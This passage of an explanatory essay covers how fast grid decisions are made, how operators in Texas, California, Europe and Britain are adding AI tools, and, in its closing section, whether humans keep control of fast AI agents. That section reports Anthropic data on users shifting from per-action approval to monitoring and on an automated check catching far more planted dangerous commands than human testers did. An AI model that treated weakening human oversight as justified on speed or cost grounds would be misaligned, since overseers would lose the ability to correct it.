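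Responsibility also depends on honest records. After the June 2026 heatwave, a whistleblower made allegations about NESO's operational decisions and record-keeping. NESO commissioned an outside investigation and withheld its frequency and voltage figures for June, while Ofgem opened its own review. The investigation found no evidence that NESO had told staff to suppress records, according to EconoTimes' *Britain's Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026).

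In November, however, a report found serious failings in governance and culture that weakened oversight of the electricity supply (Prickett, 2026, *Governance and culture failings at UK power grid operator*). NESO's chief executive, Fintan Slye, resigned in early December (Young, 2026, *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership*).

The allegations were about people and management, and no one in these accounts blamed the dispatch software. Still, an engineer's approval helps a regulator only if the record of it is complete. Five months before the heatwave, NESO had presented plans for the control room that included systems to log key decisions and the reasons for them.

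## Which grid decisions have stayed slow, and why?

Control-room engineers work to a five-minute cycle, but many of the decisions that shape their work still take a day, a season or a decade. *Response of the New York Independent System Operator, Inc*, a filing by New York's grid operator, lists six time frames for balancing wind and solar power, from the six seconds between regulation signals to the time it takes to invest in new equipment. Computers have improved the calculations behind the slower decisions, but people don't make those decisions much more often.

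| Decision | Usual pace | What mainly keeps it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead commitment | Once a day | Start-up times, fuel and water planning, hedging |
| Maintenance outages | Months ahead | The work itself, and the few seasons with spare capacity |
| Reserve and reliability standards | Years | Disagreement about what an outage costs and how much risk to accept |
| Price caps | Years, or months after a crisis | Disagreement about who should pay in a shortage |
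| Market rules | Several years | Consultation, legal approval, software and testing |
| New lines and plants | Five to twenty years | Permits, manufacturing and construction |

### Why there is still a day-ahead market

Slow-starting plants need a decision hours ahead, and some plants that respond quickly also need notice. Dams in the Pacific Northwest can change their output a lot if their owners know the schedule a day ahead, because that is when the owners have to plan the flow of water. The owners have much less freedom to change output in real time.

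Companies also use the day-ahead market to lock in a price. Suppose a retailer expects its customers to use 100 MWh in a certain hour and buys that amount a day ahead for $40 per MWh. Overnight a power plant fails, the real-time price rises to $400, and customers use 110 MWh. The retailer pays $4,000 for the first 100 MWh and $4,000 for the other ten. Without the day-ahead purchase, it would have paid $44,000. It still has a strong reason to ask customers to use less, since each extra MWh costs $400.

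Faster computers don't remove either of these needs, but a grid can meet them in other ways. Australia's main market, for example, has never had a formal day-ahead auction. Plant owners there decide for themselves when to start their plants, and companies hedge through private contracts.

### California's fifteen-minute proposal

California's operator tried to keep the day-ahead market but divide it into shorter steps. Tretheway, Poage and Nethercutt (2019), in *Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Phase 1*, proposed replacing its 24 hourly schedules with 96 fifteen-minute ones. They illustrated the problem with the last hour of 5 February 2018, when demand was falling:

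| Quarter-hour | Hourly schedule | Approximate fifteen-minute schedule | Real-time demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00–23:15 | 21,500 MW | 22,000 MW | 22,150 MW |
| 23:15–23:30 | 21,500 MW | 21,750 MW | 22,000 MW |
| 23:30–23:45 | 21,500 MW | 21,500 MW | 21,600 MW |
| 23:45–24:00 | 21,500 MW | 21,000 MW | 21,200 MW |

With shorter scheduling steps, the average gap between schedule and demand falls from about 390 MW to 175 MW. Solar power, whose output could change by 3,500 MW from one hour to the next, made the gaps larger. California's own plants had to cover the difference in real time, which left them less able to handle forecast errors. Shorter steps would also have let the northwestern dams follow demand more closely.

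The difficulty was deciding which plants to switch on. A plant is either on or off in each interval, so over a day it has 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible on-off patterns with hourly steps and 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) with fifteen-minute steps. Minimum running times rule out most of these patterns and good software never checks them all, but shorter steps still make the problem much harder. CAISO's *Day-Ahead Market Enhancements 15-Minute Granularity* (September 2018) announced a delay because tests had raised doubts about whether the software could finish in time.

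The 2019 version was a compromise, with fifteen-minute schedules for energy but hourly decisions about starting plants. Even this needed more computing time, so CAISO first wanted to move the deadline for companies' bids from 10:00 to 9:00. It then settled on 9:30 so that it could take account of more of the morning's gas trades.

The compromise gave up one of the main benefits of fifteen-minute starts, which is that they spread out the power added as plants come on. A gas plant that can't run below 100 MW adds at least that much when it starts, so five such plants starting on the hour add at least 500 MW at once.

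CAISO deferred the plan in May 2019. *Day Ahead Market Enhancement* (Tretheway, 2019) lists the loss of this benefit among the reasons, along with high costs for CAISO and the companies and doubts about how much flexibility the imports would add. Support among the companies was also waning. Computing limits therefore contributed to the deferral by weakening the proposal until its benefits no longer seemed worth the cost.

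### Europe's answer to the same problem

Europe went ahead with fifteen-minute day-ahead trading because the law required it. EU rules set the intervals used to charge companies for imbalances at fifteen minutes from January 2025, with an exemption for Ireland, and require that companies be able to trade in intervals at least as short. The exchanges missed that date. SDAC (2025) planned the change for June, but it took effect in October.

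The European auction was easier to calculate in one respect, because plant owners make most of the decisions about starting their plants. But it had to match fifteen-minute, half-hourly and hourly offers together, which raised the number of periods from 24 to 168. *SDAC’s move to 15-minute market time units* (2025), by N-SIDE, which develops the matching algorithm, reports that the time allowed for the calculation rose from 17 to 30 minutes.

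The exchanges also simplified the offers companies could make. Previously, a plant owner could make an offer conditional on earning a minimum income, such as enough to cover start-up costs. *Decision No 13/2024* (2024), from the EU's energy regulation agency, ACER, removed these offers after the exchanges explained that the algorithm took too long to handle them alongside fifteen-minute products. The exchanges had proposed keeping them available for six months in case the reform failed, but ACER refused because the law didn't allow a return to hourly trading.

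According to SDAC, the exchanges also abolished their second auctions to leave more time for the daily process. These auctions had reopened bidding when the first result was extreme, so companies could reconsider their offers. Other checks for mistaken bids remained.

### Maintenance and construction

Some decisions are slow because the work they schedule is slow. The Waterford 3 nuclear plant in Louisiana has to shut down every 18 months for refuelling, according to Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025). Entergy, which owns the plant, usually schedules maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is lower. MISO, whose territory extends south to Louisiana, checks whether the grid can run without the plants that are due for maintenance and can order a different date.

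Market rules can shift these dates too. Under MISO's seasonal rules, an owner that has sold a plant's capacity must replace it or pay a penalty for each day of planned outage beyond 31 in one season. A 40-day outage within one season exceeds the limit by nine days, but an outage of the same length that runs from one season into the next, with 20 days in each, stays under it. Entergy says it now starts or finishes more outages outside its usual windows as a result. The rule gives owners a reason to keep outages short, but also to move them closer to summer or winter, when the grid needs the plants most.

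Getting permission for a new transmission line can take far longer than building it. The developers of SunZia, which runs about 550 miles through New Mexico and Arizona, spent roughly 17 years on planning and permits before construction began in 2023. Better software can speed up the studies, but people still have to decide whose land the line should cross.

### How much is an hour of power worth?

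Reliability standards require a judgement about values as well as engineering. North American planners commonly aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. Britain's standard is an average of three hours a year in which the market can't fully meet demand. Its government derived that figure from the cost of a new plant and the value customers put on avoiding an outage:

hours per year = annual cost of capacity / value of lost load

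Dividing the £47 yearly cost of a kilowatt of capacity by the £17 value of a kilowatt-hour not supplied gives 2.8 hours a year, which the government rounded to three. If shortages lasted longer than that, another plant would be worth its cost. If the value of lost power were twice as high, the standard would be 1.4 hours. Computers can estimate how often shortages will happen, but whether another plant is worth its cost also depends on whose losses count and how officials measure them.

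Price caps involve a related dispute about who should pay. In 2024, Texas regulators valued lost power at about $35,000 per MWh for planning studies but kept the wholesale price cap at $5,000. At the cap, a plant that runs only in shortages earns about a seventh of that value. A higher cap would encourage more plants and batteries, but it would also cost unprotected buyers more in an emergency and reward companies that withhold power. Regulators lowered the cap in January 2022, after prices stayed at the previous limit of $9,000 for days during the February 2021 winter storm and some buyers went bankrupt.

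A price cap can also make the market software reject part of a bid that is above the market price. In an example from N-SIDE, a buyer wants 300 MW for a whole hour and offers €3,500 per MWh. Sellers offer 200 MW in the first half-hour and 400 MW in the second, so the buyer can get only 200 MW throughout. The price in the second half-hour is €50. The first half-hour would have to cost €6,950 for the hourly price to average €3,500, but Europe's cap is €4,000. The hourly price is therefore €2,025, and the buyer still goes without 100 MW. This couldn't happen to such a simple bid until the market combined different interval lengths.

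### Who may order a blackout?

American rules make specific organisations responsible for acting when the grid is in danger. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires transmission operators, and the organisations that balance each area, to keep their areas reliable by acting themselves or by issuing "Operating Instructions". Power plants and local distributors must obey unless an instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A related rule gives the same force to instructions from a reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region and has the highest authority.

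NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a person has to give it. Other NERC rules require certified staff on shift and plans for disconnecting customers manually. Control-room staff also have the authority to approve or refuse planned maintenance on the equipment they use to monitor and control the grid. The rules still allow automation, since software sends routine dispatch targets and relays disconnect customers automatically. But the rules also mean that a human operator can order customers disconnected before the relays act, and that local companies can't delay the order by disputing it.

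MISO used this authority near New Orleans on Sunday 25 May 2025. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a tornado had disabled one of the four major lines into the area in March. Four plants were on planned outages that MISO had approved, and eight more had unplanned outages. At 4:00 p.m., a study found that losing one more large line could start cascading failures. NERC's rules required action within 30 minutes.

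At about 4:20, MISO ordered Entergy to disconnect 500 MW of demand, and soon afterwards ordered another utility, Cleco, to disconnect 100 MW. Entergy's own software still showed that rerouting power would solve the problem, and MISO staff had said the same at 12:56. When Entergy's staff called to ask, MISO told them for the first time that the rerouting plan wouldn't work. Entergy later learned that MISO's more extensive model had shown a voltage problem.

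Entergy complied anyway. Its local control center had disconnected only 75 MW by 4:39, so transmission staff began opening larger circuit breakers, which cut off whole areas at once. At 4:53 the potential overload dropped below MISO's emergency threshold. Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025) reports that about 100,000 customers lost power. Entergy restored power to its last customers at 10:41 p.m.

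People made the final decision, but they acted on a computer study that indicated an emergency, and they had little time to find out why two models gave different results. Slower decisions about maintenance had already limited their options. Entergy says that Waterford 3 and another plant, both offline for planned maintenance, could have prevented the blackout or made it smaller if they had been running. MISO had reviewed those outages and had not asked for new dates.

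### Adding slow layers on purpose

After shelving the fifteen-minute plan, California redesigned its day-ahead market so that it will also buy capacity that can change output quickly if the next day's forecast proves wrong. RTO Insider's *CAISO, WEIM Approve Day-ahead Market Enhancements* (2023) reports that the responsible boards approved the changes in May 2023. CAISO's *Day ahead market enhancements* gives a scheduled start of 1 May 2026, about eight years after the project began. The changes are meant to address some of the uncertainty while there is still time to start more plants, instead of leaving all of it to real-time dispatch.

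Some problems are too hard for a fast controller to solve from scratch. *A Three-Tier Time-Scale Architecture for Controlling Complex Nonlinear Systems* (Kungurtsev, 2025) proposes adding an offline layer for tasks such as managing water flow for hydropower. This layer could spend one to three years building a catalogue of solutions before the system starts running. A middle layer would use the catalogue to update its plans every few minutes or hours, and a real-time layer would follow those plans. The paper contains no test results, but it shows why more computing power can lead engineers to add a slow layer instead of removing one.

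Stock exchanges have added delays for a different reason, to interrupt automatic trading that has gone wrong. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover when trading resumed. US regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far, and later limited the prices at which shares could trade.

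These pauses have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many were funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares weren't trading. In March 2020, market-wide halts of 15 minutes took effect on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. China's market-wide halts failed in January 2016. Their limits were so tight that investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended the system after four trading days.

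A power grid has to keep running even when its market is suspended. In June 2022, a run of high prices in Australia triggered an emergency cap of A$300 per MWh. Coal and gas were so expensive that many plants would have lost money at that price, so their owners withdrew them. AEMO, the market operator, suspended the whole market for nine days and directed plants to run. The suspension gave people more decisions to make, unlike a pause on a stock exchange, which mainly gives them time to think.

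Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more permanent slowdown in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Stock exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so when news changes a share's value, the fastest trader can buy from someone who hasn't yet updated an old price. Under the proposal, exchanges would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at one price. A trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster would then benefit only if the news arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, or 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, traders would have to compete on price.

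The evidence that traders race for speed is stronger than the evidence that frequent auctions would solve the problem. Budish and colleagues found that as traders became faster, the median duration of price gaps between two closely related investments fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) found that races between fast traders accounted for about a fifth of trading in large British shares. Exchanges have used frequent auctions mostly as a sideline. Cboe's European version grew quickly in 2018, when new EU rules restricted private trading venues, so some traders may have used it to get around those limits. In 2020, Taiwan's exchange replaced auctions every few seconds with continuous trading.

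Electricity dispatch already resembles a batch auction. It collects offers and clears them together every five minutes, so companies gain nothing by submitting an offer a millisecond before their rivals. If operators switched to continuous dispatch, they would have to avoid starting a race to submit offers first.

### Do the people who set the rules keep control?

One reading of this history is that people have kept the decisions that matter. Software chooses which battery to use, but people decide how many shortages to tolerate, how high prices may go and who has to obey in an emergency. They can also change those decisions. Texas lowered its price cap within a year of the storm. In 2022 a formula was due to raise Europe's cap to €5,000, but the exchanges and ACER suspended the increase.

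The opposite reading is that rule-makers' choices are narrowing, because each rule has to be one the software can handle in time. California couldn't get fifteen-minute plant starts, and European companies lost minimum-income offers and second auctions. Changing an existing rule can also take years, as with the Texas merger of energy and reserves. Australia left its A$300 emergency cap unchanged from 2008 and raised it to A$600 only after the market broke down.

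Each reading fits some of the cases. People seem to control numbers such as caps and reliability targets, which they can change without redesigning the software. They have less control over which kinds of offers and checks a market can include. This limit isn't entirely new, since hourly markets also used simplified descriptions of what plants could do. California's companies also objected to the cost of the reform.

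The proposals that operators reject would provide better evidence. If CAISO's software can now handle fifteen-minute plant starts but CAISO still prefers hourly ones, cost is the main obstacle. If operators keep dropping popular options because the software can't finish in time, and don't bring them back when computers improve, people's choices are narrowing.

Operators could also rerun past days with different caps, reserve requirements and safety margins. If these changes greatly affect costs and the risk of blackouts, the people who set these rules still have a lot of influence. Regulators would also need to know how long it takes to correct a rule after someone shows it is causing harm, because the right to change rules is much less useful if the grid has changed by the time the new ones take effect.

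## Is AI starting to take over the slow grid decisions?

People define the problem that dispatch software solves by choosing which costs to minimise and which limits to respect, and a faster computer finds the answer sooner. In planning and scheduling, much of the work is defining the problem. An engineer studying a new data center, for example, first has to choose which future power plants to assume, which failures to test and how much risk to accept. A faster computer doesn't make those choices, but AI might, because a model trained on past cases or written documents can suggest assumptions that nobody programmed.

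An AI system can inform people with a forecast, recommend an action, or decide and act without anyone's approval. As of late 2026, the systems that grid operators describe for these slower tasks mostly inform people, and several planned ones would recommend actions.

### Who may connect to the grid?

A new power plant or large consumer needs a study before it can connect to the grid. ERCOT's *Section 5* (2025), part of the Texas planning rules, divides the full study for a power plant into four parts, which cover normal flows and voltages, short-circuit currents, stability after a disturbance, and the equipment the connection would need. Staff time can limit the pace of these studies as much as computing does. Fernandes (2024), an ERCOT manager, explains in the presentation *Generator Interconnection Studies* that each project moves forward independently, but the process can look like a queue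 when staff are short.

Requests from large consumers to connect to the grid have grown enormously. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that data centers make up almost 90% of the Texas queue. The queue totals 438 GW, about 4.8 times the state's record demand of 91 GW, set in July 2026, so planners have to guess which projects are real.

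Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that the grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on machine learning for connection planning. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT's own review, lists predicting which proposed power plants will be built as a possible use.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would leave a decision to make. Suppose ten data centers of 1,000 MW each apply to connect, and a model correctly gives each an independent 20% chance of being built. On average, two will be built.

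| New network capacity | Chance that it is too small |
|---|---|
| 2,000 MW | 32% |
| 3,000 MW | 12% |
| 4,000 MW | 3% |

The model can't determine which row to choose, because that depends on who pays for unused lines and who waits if there are too few. Real data centers all depend on demand for AI, so many may succeed or fail together, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than the table suggests.

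A forecast could still partly determine which projects go ahead, even if its official role is only to inform people. If planners started with the projects rated most likely to succeed, a low score might delay a project until its backers gave up. The forecast would then look correct, even though it had helped stop the project.

Other organisations are trying AI on connection studies. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy have had success streamlining parts of the process.

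For these studies, engineers need to know how an inverter will behave, but its manufacturer may keep the control software secret. Researchers at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained a model to imitate such equipment without access to its inner workings. The average error was below 5% over a range of operating conditions, according to T&D World's *Researchers at DOE’s Oak Ridge National Laboratory Develop Dynamic Modeling Method* (2025). This could help with the problem Dall'Anese and colleagues raised, that engineers can't certify a grid's stability without every company's models. But a low average error is little evidence of accuracy in the rare conditions in which equipment disconnects, and those matter most in a stability study. The model gives planners better information but doesn't approve anything.

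Some of the recent speed-up has come from changing the rules instead of the software. In November 2026, federal regulators approved changes to MISO's study process, which covers about 125 GW of generation and storage. MISO had said the studies would otherwise be delayed (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

Politicians can also change the requirements a project has to meet. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-center connection request in the state. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that the state could refuse projects that don't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. A model trained on earlier requests would probably not have learned to give those criteria the same weight.

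### Forecasts and error checks in Texas

ERCOT already uses machine learning to forecast how much energy batteries will have left and how much power large flexible consumers will use. Every hour, the tool forecasts the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. It averages forecasts from several models and adds a separate model for some extreme weather.

Staff use these forecasts to identify and analyse problems in the market. When ERCOT starts a gas plant because it expects the batteries to run low, a person still gives the order but may have no independent way to estimate how much energy the batteries have.

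ERCOT is also developing a tool to help people check the existing software. Most price errors in its real-time market come from bad input data, and some have gone unnoticed for more than six months. The current check relies on fixed rules and takes a lot of staff time. The new tool would look for unusual combinations of inputs and prices and suggest a cause. ERCOT reports promising early results but gives no error rate.

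Machine learning could also widen the range of situations that operators study. ERCOT has to limit the number of cases it examines in real time because calculating how to run the grid safely after a failure takes so long. A trained model could estimate the answers quickly, and the slower calculation could then check the most worrying cases. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT's research programme includes machine-learning models for a closely related calculation.

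A more ambitious idea in ERCOT's review is for language models to recommend emergency actions, including disconnecting customers. AI would then be advising on decisions like the one MISO faced near New Orleans in May 2025, when staff had 30 minutes to act and two computer models gave conflicting results. A language model might explain the conflict faster than people could by phone. It might also give a convincing but wrong explanation that nobody had time to check.

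ERCOT says it has adopted AI slowly partly because a model's output is hard to explain, data is scattered, and too few staff are trained in machine learning. Language models have improved greatly since the August 2025 review, but those improvements don't solve the data and staffing problems.

### The Genesis Mission's grid projects

The US government is funding similar tools through the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science and energy. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the tools are meant to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time. These are aims rather than measured results. The Oak Ridge result came out in May 2025, before the government launched the programme that November.

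The three aims would give AI different amounts of influence. A faster connection study informs a planner, while real-time support could range from a warning to a recommended instruction. "Managing" operations could give AI even more influence, depending on whether the grid operator using the tool requires someone to approve its output.

### Volta and the British control room

Britain's plans for AI in the control room are unusually detailed. NESO has a programme called Volta, which is separate from the dispatch platform that British engineers already use. Ahmadi, in *Control room evolution*, a presentation by the programme's manager, describes how the parts would fit together:

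1. Machine-learning models estimate demand, renewable output, power flows to other countries and the state of the network.
2. The software turns these estimates into a range of possible futures, with a probability for each.
3. An optimizer searches for a schedule that works over the next couple of hours, instead of solving each interval separately.
4. Engineers see several scenarios and their risks, along with suggested actions.

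The best time to use a battery can depend on how likely the wind is to drop. Suppose the engineer can use the battery now to replace gas power costing £80 per MWh, or save its energy for the evening. The saved energy will replace power costing £200 per MWh if the wind drops, but only £60 if it doesn't.

Saving the battery is worthwhile on average if the chance of the wind dropping is more than about 14%. If the model estimates a 20% chance, the expected saving in the evening is £88, so the optimizer recommends waiting. At 10%, the expected saving is £74, so it recommends using the battery now. An engineer can reject either recommendation, but would need a reason to doubt the probability, which is much harder to check than a frequency reading. Some engineers might also save the battery at 10% because a shortage would be worse than its price suggests.

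According to NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy and Action Plan* (2026), Volta's purpose is to "aid real-time decision-making". The plan's targets for the two financial years to March 2028 include a tool called Advanced Scheduling Advice and, later, a "Grand Optimiser". Ahmadi's roadmap, which runs to late 2027, includes a shadowing period in which the new tools run alongside the existing ones in the control room.

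NESO also plans to use AI in slower decisions. An AI Planning Advisor would first support regional energy plans and then the wider planning process, and another tool would generate scenarios for planners to study. A new system for connection requests is meant to use AI from start to finish. NESO says the current process relies on slow, manual submissions and reviews, so much of the benefit could come from handling documents faster.

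Dynamic Reserve Setting, another of NESO's AI tools, is closer to making a policy decision. It estimates how much reserve the grid needs as conditions change, rather than relying on a more static requirement. NESO lists its deployment as a milestone in the same plan. People would still choose how much risk of a shortage to accept, but they would less often set the megawatts of reserve themselves.

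These plans would allow AI to do more than advise. Ahmadi lists "enhanced or automated operator decision support" among the programme's goals, and NESO includes a "Safe Path to Automation" among its intended outcomes for 2031. Neither phrase specifies which decisions NESO would automate or what evidence it would need first.

### New York asks utilities what they use

Regulators need to know where utilities use AI before they can judge any of this. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted standards, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities will then have to file twice a year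 and state whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning.

The known uses of AI so far are mostly outside the control room. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. The closest of these uses to a planning decision is at the utility National Grid, which uses a system called GridCARE to find network capacity for large consumers.

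The commission's concerns include invented answers, bias, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that it also cited a "growing dependency" on AI as a risk. A list of systems is a sensible start, but it can't measure dependency by itself. Two utilities could report the same forecasting tool even if one has staff who regularly correct it and the other no longer has anyone who could forecast without it. Regulators would learn more from how often staff overrule each system and from exercises in which staff have to work without it.

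The order also covers only part of the grid. Utilities run the local networks, while a separate system operator, NYISO, dispatches the state's power plants.

### What the rules require

Most American rules that affect AI in grid operation were written for other purposes. NERC's security standards restrict where operators can run critical software, and according to ERCOT's review, the definitions in those standards may need to change before operators can fully use cloud computing. These restrictions slow the adoption of AI but don't set a standard for how well an AI system must perform. Under NERC's operating rules, an AI system could draft an Operating Instruction, but a staff member would still have to issue it.

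The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The developer of such a system has to manage its risks, keep records and test its accuracy. People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The Act also mentions their tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

These duties probably cover only some of the AI used on the grid. The Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, such as those that monitor water pressure. An AI system that detects dangerous voltages might qualify, but one that forecasts demand or sorts connection requests probably wouldn't. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

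### Who makes the final decision?

| Task | Role of AI | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Connection studies in Texas | Research; would inform | ERCOT, network companies and state officials |
| Texas battery and demand forecasts | In use; informs | ERCOT staff |
| Genesis Mission grid tools | In development; would inform or recommend | The operators and utilities that adopt them |
| Volta's scheduling advice | Target; would recommend | NESO's engineers |
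| British planning tools | Target; would inform or recommend | NESO's planners, within rules set by government and Ofgem |

On this evidence, AI has not taken over any of these decisions, but it has begun to supply some of the estimates behind them. Under the British plans, it would also make recommendations. The table can't show how often people would accept those recommendations or whether they would notice a bad one.

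NESO's shadowing period is a good opportunity to compare Volta's advice with engineers' own choices. Engineers could record their choices before seeing the advice, and NESO could later check how both would have turned out. Once engineers start each day by reading the advice, their choices will no longer be independent of it.

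## What does the grid's history predict about human control of AI agents?

Most of the AI that grid operators plan to use for slow decisions would inform or advise people. AI agents instead act on their own, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. Some people expect humans to lose control of agents because agents are so much faster. People have worked alongside much faster machines on the grid for decades, so the grid's history offers a way to test that expectation.

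### The argument from speed

The argument has four steps:

1. Cheaper computation lets machines make each decision faster.
2. A person still needs about as long as before to read and approve a decision.
3. Competition penalises anyone who waits for approval.
4. Human approval therefore retreats to slower and more general choices, such as goals and limits.

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions to finish a job. A person needs 30 seconds to approve each action, or two minutes to review all 20 together.

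| Agent's time per action | Human approval | Total time | Share spent on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Each action | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 3 seconds | Each action | 11 minutes | 91% |
| 3 seconds | One review of all 20 | 3 minutes | 67% |
| 3 seconds | None | 1 minute | 0% |

If a person still approves every action, an agent that works 20 times faster gets the job done less than three times as fast. Speeding up the agent further would save at most one more minute, while reviewing the actions together would save eight minutes and keep a person involved, so bulk approval is a natural compromise.

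The grid supports most of this argument. British engineers, for example, now approve a total for a group of batteries instead of each battery's instruction. But the grid is weak evidence for the third step, because a system operator has no competitors in its own area. Grid operators sped up to save money, follow regulators' orders or keep up with physical changes, so their history doesn't show whether competition would make AI companies do the same.

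If the argument is right about AI agents, it makes three predictions that could turn out to be false:

- *Approval becomes more general.* People stop approving single actions, approve work in bulk, and then only monitor it. The prediction fails if people keep checking each action as agents get faster.
- *People keep the slow decisions.* They still choose goals, limits and investments. The prediction fails if agents take over these choices as well.
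- *Accidents lead to new slow layers.* After a serious failure, people add a pause or a review. The prediction fails if companies respond only with faster automatic checks, or don't respond at all.

Developers choose how their agents work, so speed alone doesn't determine how much control people keep. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. It describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent could still ask before every step. The first prediction is therefore about what developers and users will choose when asking slows them down.

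### From approving actions to watching them

The most detailed public data come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they switched to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750 sessions.

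Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

That fits the prediction, but the interruption figures are weaker evidence than they look. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, each turn leaves more time to interrupt, so they could interrupt a larger share of turns without watching any more closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, while warier users gave up.

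Approval was also less common where it would have required the most work. For agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex.

By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that asking users to approve each action wasn't working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. From 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans used an automated check by default, which allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

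Users rejected more general requests more often. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of single actions. Part of this gap arises because most commands are routine and a user may reject a plan just to refine it. But we would also expect such a gap from the argument from speed if people save their attention for the choices that matter more.

The new default also shifted some control from users to Anthropic. Users could still choose another setting, but Anthropic now decided what most of them would see. In Texas, decisions similarly moved from power companies to the grid operator.

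### What human approval caught

Anthropic also tested whether approval protected anyone. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. The automated check then judged the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
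| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The table also shows that a person would add little as a second line of defence. Testers rejected only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. They did better on the commands that the check caught anyway, rejecting 15%.

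These numbers help explain why a company might drop approval even without pressure from competitors. Suppose one command in a thousand would cause $10,000 of damage, an average of $10 per command. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and takes 30 seconds to check each command, each check costs $0.83. Checking is worthwhile if the engineer catches 17% of the harmful commands, because each check then prevents an average of $1.70 of damage, but not if the engineer catches 5%, because the average falls to $0.50.

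If the automated check is already running, adding the engineer's review prevents only about $0.06 of damage per command. But if the same rare mistake would cost $1 million, the review prevents about $5.70 of damage per command and is worth paying for again. Human approval should therefore last longest for actions that could do great harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

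The experiment has limits. Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers weren't protecting their own work. People who know they are looking for dangerous commands might catch more. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

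### Who decides what to build

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides evidence on the second prediction. It uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

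This resembles the division of work on the grid, where people set the limits and software finds a solution within them. But the agent made about 30% of the planning decisions, whereas dispatch software chooses no part of its own objective. The figures are also averages over seven months, so they can't show whether people's share is stable or shrinking. The study left out sessions without a user present, in which people probably make fewer of the decisions.

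People may also be spending more of their effort on supervision. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, cites a figure from Anthropic's report on its own workforce. The share of agent sessions spent managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking results rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Software was doing part of this supervision, because these were agent sessions.

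None of this covers investment. Anthropic has begun publishing how it divides its computing power, but that doesn't show how much the people who approved that division relied on AI.

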